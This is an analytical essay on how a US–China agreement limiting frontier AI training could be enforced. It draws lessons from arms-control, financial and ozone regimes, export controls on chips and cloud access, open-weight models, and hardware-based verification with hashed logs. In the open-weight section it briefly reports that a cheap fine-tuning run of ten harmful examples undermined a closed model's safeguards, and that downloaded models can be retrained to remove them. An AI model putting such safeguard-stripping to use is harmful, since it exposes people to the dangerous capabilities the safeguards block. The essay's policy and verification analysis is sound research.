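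### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Its members are supposed to share information about their laboratories every year, but many do not.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the plant. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits had stopped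 by the mid-1990s.

States spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would expose the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories without catching determined cheats. The argument had some force, because a laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much of the same equipment. But without a trusted inspector, a government also struggles to disprove a false accusation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council voted down an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour, and there was no inspectorate that could have examined the claim.

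### Rivals who inspected each other

American and Soviet inspectors achieved much more under treaties that covered only their own countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with each other's inspectors watching.

American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector held outside the missile, without learning how the Soviet warheads worked.

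Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, relying on its own intelligence. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after five years of argument failed to resolve the dispute.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. They carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

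These treaties are the closest match to an agreement between the United States and China on frontier training. Both sides had something to lose, and each could respond to cheating by building more weapons. Inspectors did careful and sometimes ingenious work for decades without a UN agency. However, their work depended on the two governments continuing to talk to each other, and neither treaty gave other countries independent findings on whether the two sides were complying.

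### A network that works without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 required states, including the United States, China and Russia. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with about 300 stations that detect shock waves in the ground, low-frequency sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles or gases.

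The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than one kiloton and took place before many of the stations existed. The network might still miss very small explosions, and inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's organisation supplies data and analysis, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each of the six tests, but North Korea has not disarmed.

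AI negotiators could borrow the idea of building the monitoring system before the treaty is complete. The detection method is less transferable. Shock waves from a nuclear test cross borders, so a station in Japan can record them without the tester's consent, but a training run sends no such signal to a neighbouring country.

### Punishment by banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, is not based on a treaty. It writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and experts from other governments assess how well each country meets them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on its "grey list" and promise to follow an action plan. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on its "black list" of the worst cases.

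Banks treat a place on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list as a warning, although it carries no fine. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country is listed. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022. It completed a 34-point plan, and its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of financing terrorism. Most of the jurisdictions that the FATF has listed have since made reforms and left.

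The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done better at changing laws than at stopping crime. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but found that their results in practice were much weaker. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of criminal money. Powerful countries also get gentler treatment. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

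An AI version could rate how well states supervise their developers, and chip sellers, insurers or cloud companies could act on the ratings. This might influence a small country that wants to attract data centres. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which already have most of the computing power and could pressure the assessors.

### Counting chips is easier than counting models

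Proposals for an IAEA for AI usually treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, and chips look easier to control in one respect, the number of suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield also estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

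Even a large programme can go undetected. Inspectors and foreign intelligence services overlooked most of Iraq's nuclear programme, which needed big buildings, a lot of electricity and thousands of workers. But Iraq could build its machines largely from ordinary industrial parts, whereas a state that wanted 100,000 advanced chips would have to get them from one of a few makers, which could keep records of every sale. Those records would help inspectors find undeclared chips.

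*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could be used for AI. One candidate is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists that nuclear plants submit. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. A public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and chip shipments is rated most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without asking any government. The IAEA has such a database for nuclear matters, which it updates twice a day and checks against states' reports and its own inspections.

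These tools are much less useful once a model exists. An inventory can show that 25 kilograms of uranium are missing from a plant, but it can't show that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original weights and all the chips are still there. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, accept that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

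A stolen model is less like nuclear material than like a germ, which a laboratory can grow from a tiny sample, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A treaty to limit large training runs could therefore draw on nuclear experience, but that experience is of little use for a ban on possessing a particular model.

### A danger threshold that keeps moving

Nuclear inspectors also know how much material to worry about. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, so ThePrint could report that the stockpile was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Some physicists think a skilled designer would need far less than 25 kilograms,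 but the agreed figure is still useful because everybody measures against it.

AI has no equivalent. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra legal duties, but nobody claims that a model becomes catastrophic at that point. Belfield describes compute as a stand-in for capability, which regulators use because they often learn what a model can do only after training.

Training compute also becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capability over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ in a little over two years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed slowly since 1945, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its compute threshold and inspect more and more sites, many of them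 doing harmless work.

Even a perfect count of FLOP would not show what a developer was training. Fujimoto and Benz stress that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as the neutron readings that distinguished the two Soviet missiles. They think AI has no comparable test that can reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

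### The wider case against the analogy

Critics of an IAEA for AI, whose arguments Hatz collects, also object that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. They add that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima, and that the technology moves faster than diplomats can. The IAEA took six years after the discovery in Iraq to produce the Additional Protocol, and Iran has still not ratified the one it signed in 2003.

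Private ownership is the weakest of these objections. OPCW inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants, and the IAEA routinely inspects privately run nuclear plants. The lack of agreement is a more serious objection, though Brundage, like Amodei, thinks states could start with the few dangers that almost everyone wants to prevent.

Despite these doubts about verification, Mauricio Baker thinks, in a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level they have already handled in nuclear arms control, provided they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. The nuclear record can't confirm this, because it is a claim about what engineers could achieve.

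Hatz defends such comparisons differently, arguing that they can be useful where they fail. For instance, today's negotiators can learn from the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy to avoid freezing one country's lead. This is fair, but it is a stronger argument for studying the IAEA than for copying it.

Wasil considers it unrealistic to expect constant compliance with any international agreement, because states' attitudes and incentives change. Wasil argues that an AI agreement should give researchers time to learn how to understand and control advanced AI, but need not delay it forever. By that standard, even an eight-year freeze like North Korea's would be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

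The time between a violation and its consequences may be the hardest difference to overcome. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the rules. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of weapon-usable uranium within about a month. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take months, but others, such as switching off a safety feature that was slowing down automated research, might take hours or even seconds. Monthly inspections would be too late for the fastest changes. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could watch continuously, but he doesn't think anyone knows yet how well that would work.

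## What can be done about states and companies that stay outside?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly dealt with states that had agreed to let them in. An AI agreement would also have to deal with states that never sign and companies that move to those states. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, four kinds of outsider could undermine it, and each needs something from others.

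| Outsider | What it needs from others | Effect on the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| A major power that refuses to join | China needs foreign chips and chipmaking tools; the United States needs chips made in Taiwan | Can defeat it |
| A small state that hosts data centres | Chips, investment and customers | Weakens it, unless enough chips collect there for a run above the limit |
| A company that moves, or serves customers from abroad | A host state, chips and customers | Weakens it |
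| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | A developer willing to release one | Barely affects it, but can defeat a ban on using the model |

The United States or China could train models above the limit regardless of what other countries had signed, and the other would then have little reason to hold back. Other states that might host such training are in a weaker position. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states. Those states could still accumulate enough untracked chips for a forbidden training run. A company that relocates can take its staff and models, but it still needs someone to supply a large data centre.

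People who download models are far more numerous and, individually, far less capable. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A limit on training could therefore still work even if millions of people downloaded models, while a ban on using a particular dangerous model might fail once that model had been released publicly.

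### Denying chips and the machines that make them

Members of an agreement could refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that very few companies would have to take part. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC dominates both the manufacture of advanced processors and the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle.

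Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which members track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would halt production at any plant they could not track. Outsiders could not secretly build their own plant, because plants for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to hide.

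Belfield proposes using this leverage to reward good regulation. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. The precedent is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run such a scheme among themselves. It would leave almost all electronics trade unaffected, since these AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Belfield adds that outsiders could not rely on stockpiles for long, because chips become outdated within a few years.

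But denying an outsider new chips does not remove the ones it already has. Suppose a country with 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity could buy no more, while everyone else's capacity doubled each year. Its share would fall to about 2 per cent in three years. It could still carry out any training run it could at the start, and better methods would let it train more capable models on the same chips.

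Smuggling also weakens efforts to deny chips to outsiders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, which is a small part of a 100,000-chip cluster but more than enough to run a finished model.

The most important limit on denying chips is political, because the United States designs most of them and could not easily be denied them itself. In theory the Netherlands and Taiwan could cut it off, but Taiwan relies on American support against China. In practice, denial depends on the US government being willing to use it against others. In January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of chips such as the H200 to China and began judging them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's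 *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

### Renting chips in another country

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around controls on physical exports. American law appeared to leave a gap for remote access, since a rented chip does not cross a border. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, which would give the Commerce Department authority over such access.

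A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts exports and transfers of advanced AI chips. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop data centres in third countries from being used to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring these chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes.

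The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. This is low, because 760 H100s running at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading work across several sites. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

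On paper, a company cannot avoid these controls by moving abroad either. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports guidance from May that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates. But an intermediary can make ownership harder to see. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for China's Alibaba.

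The rule appears to hurt Chinese developers. Anonymous sources in the same Business Times article said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. With a one-year gap, a model that starts three months behind the best closed models would be 15 months behind when its successor arrives, instead of nine. Moonshot's rival Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, planned to release a much larger model in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

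These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and the rule is not the only cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and this had already delayed Z.AI. Moonshot was already short of chips before the rule. In July it stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

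### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia shows how quickly a host state can comply. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. The November rule made that harder by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

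On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that within a week Malaysia also advised operators not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed of Singapore.

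Malaysia had a great deal to lose. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of the year. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes some of these projects as at risk because they depend on Chinese demand. But without American chips, they would have no computing power to rent to any customer.

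The United States could weaken its influence over countries that host data centres if it restricts American companies from building them abroad. President Trump announced a plan to do this in November. According to Xinhua, Kenanga Research estimates that the plan might affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity. A government that expects to lose American customers anyway has less reason to turn away Chinese ones.

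### What the ozone treaty did to non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for using trade to bring in outsiders. From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from non-members. They later banned exports of CFCs to non-members, and imports from them of many products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and spray cans. A non-member could escape these measures by showing that it was following the rules anyway.

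The trade measures removed the main advantage of staying out. Without them, factories could have moved to non-members and sold CFCs to everybody else. South Korea, a major exporter of electronics, joined in 1992, and scholars usually cite the threat to its trade as one reason. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

An AI agreement could easily copy part of this. Members could refuse to sell chips to non-members and bar their own companies from renting computing power or buying AI services in those countries. A developer in a non-member state would lose its best-paying customers and its suppliers.

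Physical products would be much harder to deal with. The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A car whose engineers used a forbidden AI model would pose the same problem, because nothing in the car would show that they had used it.

The biggest producers also supported the Montreal Protocol from the start. The United States had pushed for the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing the American market. If the United States stayed out of an AI agreement, members that restricted trade with it would cut themselves off from the leading models and most of the world's computing power. Trade limits could pressure South Korea in 1992, and perhaps Malaysia today, but they are unlikely to force a superpower to join.

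### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that states set up an organisation to certify countries' regulation of AI. It would check whether each government supervised its developers properly, but would not supervise companies itself. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

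Trager and colleagues borrowed partly from civil aviation, where a similar method works. The US aviation regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more safety inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

With certification, the international organisation would not have to inspect every company. Certification would also discourage what Belfield calls "compute havens", states that attract data centres by promising lax rules. The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. Programmers now use AI to write so much software that the ban might cover nearly every modern product, and customs officers could not tell which model had been used.

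No government has adopted the proposal. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, published a year later, also requires certification but relies on withholding chips. In practice, the closest policy was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Washington alone decided each country's tier. Companies and American allies protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

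An international certifier would answer part of the complaint about the Diffusion Rule, because countries would know the standard they had to meet. But the United States would have to let foreign assessors influence where its companies could sell chips, and an administration that "totally" rejects global governance of AI will not do that.

### Offering something for joining

The ozone treaty also helped poorer countries comply. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to phase them out, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help with the costs. They set it at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

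An AI agreement could offer its members chips, computing time, money, or warnings about incidents. Many states have little computing power of their own to give up. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and the kind of chips AI needs in 30 of them. Barnett favours giving small buyers access through the cloud instead of selling them chips. This would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that inspectors could watch.

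The difficulty with offering cloud access is that a foreign government can cut it off, as the US government did in June to users of Anthropic's most capable model. A government that remembers this may prefer to run a weaker model on its own machines. The offer would be more attractive if the supplier could withdraw access only after an agreed procedure, such as a finding by the certifying organisation that the state had broken the rules.

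States can get some of the possible rewards without joining anything. Any state can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, so a promise of access to the best closed models is worth only as much as those models improve on the open one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so general benchmarks may understate it for some dangerous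 skills.

If governments required only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep dangerous knowledge behind safeguards, then within a few months anyone could download a model of similar general ability and remove its safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment that used OpenAI's own customisation service to undermine the safeguards of one of its closed models with ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The owner of a closed model can shut down such a service, but nobody can stop people from retraining a copy they have downloaded.

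Rules for the leading developers alone would therefore give defenders a few months to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new kinds of fraud. This delay would be useful but temporary, and it would be even shorter if the rules also stopped the leaders from training better models, because the followers could keep going and overtake them. The followers might slow down without stronger models to learn from. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output in training. But it would be unwise to rely on that slowdown, because the followers may make advances of their own.

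Banning the finished models would not help much. The release of Kimi K3 in July set off a debate in the United States about banning Chinese open-weight models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). By September, Washington had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla. A ban could have kept American companies from using the models, but criminals and people in other countries would still have had them. Barnett notes that the weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

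The practical remedy is to regulate developers before they release their models. Few companies can train models that are at the frontier or only months behind it, and they need large numbers of chips to do so. An agreement that covered both the United States and China would bind Moonshot, Z.AI and Amazon along with the closed developers. It could still allow open-weight releases that had passed safety tests, which matters to states that have no other way to run AI under their own control.

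### Does denial create new suppliers?

Critics of chip controls argue that a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. They can point to Huawei, which in September 2023 released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, a fellow Chinese company. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that this technology was well beyond the 14- or 16-nanometre level at which American controls were supposed to hold China. CSIS adds that American officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, even if that was very inefficient.

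Gomes argues more broadly that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smugglers, offshore data centres and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less of what they do. He cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent capable models from appearing.

Belfield replied in 2024 that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that a self-sufficient Chinese industry was still years or decades away. The events of 2026 partly support him. Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers wanted American chips badly enough to rent them abroad, and one developer expects the time between its releases to double without those chips. The November rule would hardly matter if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute. But Moonshot's best model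 was only three months behind the frontier, so four years of controls had not kept China from building very capable AI.

The effect of denying chips to an outsider depends largely on whether it can end the ban by changing its behaviour. If the United States will refuse chips to China whatever Beijing does, China's only sensible response is to build its own supply. If China could regain access by accepting limits and inspections, joining might be easier than copying ASML and TSMC. Belfield argues that his plan is better than the present controls in this respect, because it would at least give China a way to have them lifted.

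Selling some chips without such conditions has drawbacks too, although Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, which improves its ability to build frontier models. Chips sold without conditions also can no longer be offered in exchange for a commitment.

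The objection is weakest for host states. Malaysia, for example, could not build a frontier chip industry soon enough to matter to this agreement. But it could buy chips from China once Chinese manufacturers had some to spare, so if denying chips to China pushes it towards self-sufficiency, that would eventually weaken American influence over Malaysia too.

### Would an agreement between the United States and China be enough?

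An agreement between the United States and China would probably be enough at first to limit frontier training. The two countries have at least 90 per cent of the known large-scale computing power, and an agreement between two parties is easier to maintain than one among two hundred. Barnett thinks each could bring in its allies. The United States would have to persuade the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to keep restricting supplies, and most of them already take part in its export controls.

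Agreement between the United States and China would also weaken the bargaining position of host states. Malaysia can bargain today because American and Chinese companies compete for its land and electricity. If both governments refused to supply or rent from data centres that broke the training limit, an uncooperative host would have no alternative suppliers or tenants.

The arrangement would not last indefinitely, because reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power every year. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. At the highest, it would need fewer than 2,000 after one year. Many more states and companies could then train such a model, including some that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily pressure. Barnett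 proposes slowing this by restricting research into more efficient training, but researchers could move to countries without such restrictions.

On those figures, a two-country agreement might work for between one and a few years before it needed many more members. It would last longest if the two governments used that time to track chips and bring in host states, while they still controlled most of what those states wanted. Barnett warns that this would be harder if fewer countries were clearly aligned with either power.

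The tools that would enforce such an agreement are also making it harder to reach. In July, American officials and companies were in a dispute with China over allegations that Moonshot had copied American models and used export-controlled chips to develop Kimi K3. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, treats the dispute as a threat to US-China cooperation. Chip controls can make Malaysia or a relocated company comply with an agreement between the two powers. When the United States uses them against China, it gains time in the race but gives China another reason to doubt that restraint would ever bring it equal treatment.

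## Can inspectors check what a declared data centre is doing without learning its secrets?

Suppose the United States and China banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. An American developer declares a permitted run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and Chinese inspectors have to check it. The developer might be hiding a second project on the same chips, or the run might be part of a larger one spread over several sites. The inspectors could find out by reading the developer's code, training data and model weights, but no developer would agree to that because a rival could then copy them.

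Inspectors would learn little by watching a data centre from outside. During training, the chips constantly send each other updates to the model, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network. Inspectors therefore need some access to the inside, and a way to get their questions answered without seeing the underlying files.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions:

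- Did the developer do the work it declared?
- Does that work follow the rules?
- Are the declared data centres doing anything else?
- Does anyone have undeclared data centres?

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the question inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Three of the four questions concern declared facilities. The fourth, whether there are unreported sites, requires different methods.

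### Six layers of evidence

The same researchers describe six largely independent layers of verification. They designed these layers for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so small projects would be exempt.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips record and certify their own work | Needs research, and probably new chips |
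| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters pick up power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Needs research; early tests exist |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Usable now |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Usable now |

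Chips could provide the most detailed evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced a model, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted information into a program that both have examined, and get back only the result. The British AI institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests on a model without exposing it.

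Inspectors would rely on evidence from chips that the developer owns and could spend years attacking in private. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the features that would produce such evidence. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and about four more years for the new chips to spread. If chipmakers started now, the chips would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks the mechanisms could meet a lower standard than perfect security. It may be enough that tampering leaves a visible trace,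 as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

Network taps and analog sensors don't rely on the developer's chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data moving between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. Taps could capture all of that data only if manufacturers redesigned the equipment that connects the chips, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Sensors are easier to add to an existing data centre, but their evidence is less precise because they measure only physical side effects of the computing. Either device could contain hidden spying equipment, so the two governments would have to examine the designs together and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

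The other layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might reveal a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects precedents for encouraging people to come forward. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

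These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Such a government could give the forbidden work to a small, carefully chosen group and watch them closely. Lie detectors are not a solution, because scientists have not established that they are reliable, even though the CIA requires its staff to take them. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better ones because governments could abuse them. AI may also take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people who could reveal cheating.

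Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest simple measures that inspectors could take immediately, such as counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. They thought most of the other methods they examined would take years of research. If a treaty took effect tomorrow, Chinese inspectors could confirm that an American site held 100,000 chips and talk to the staff, but they would have no reliable technical proof of what the chips were computing.

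### The declaration and the sealed log

If the missing technology were in place, the check would start with a declaration. The developer would tell inspectors where its chips are, which is not very sensitive. It would also have to keep the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model, but it could store these files on its own machines and give inspectors only a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. The hashes therefore commit the developer to one account of what it did without revealing that account to inspectors.

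The log has to be complete as well as unalterable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the inspectors only the hashes. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to send the original data to a secure facility that checks it.

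A random sample is enough because cheating on a useful scale leaves many false records. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, whether the log has a million records or a trillion.

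The device also has to satisfy two governments that would each suspect the other of rigging it. Cankaya and colleagues use simple optical splitters to divide the light in the fibre and give each side its own copy of the signal, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The developer can see that only hashes are leaving, and the inspectors can see that nobody has altered them. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

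Nobody has yet built or tested the complete device, although its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant only to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, and would not detect the work itself. It can do this only if the building has no other way to communicate.

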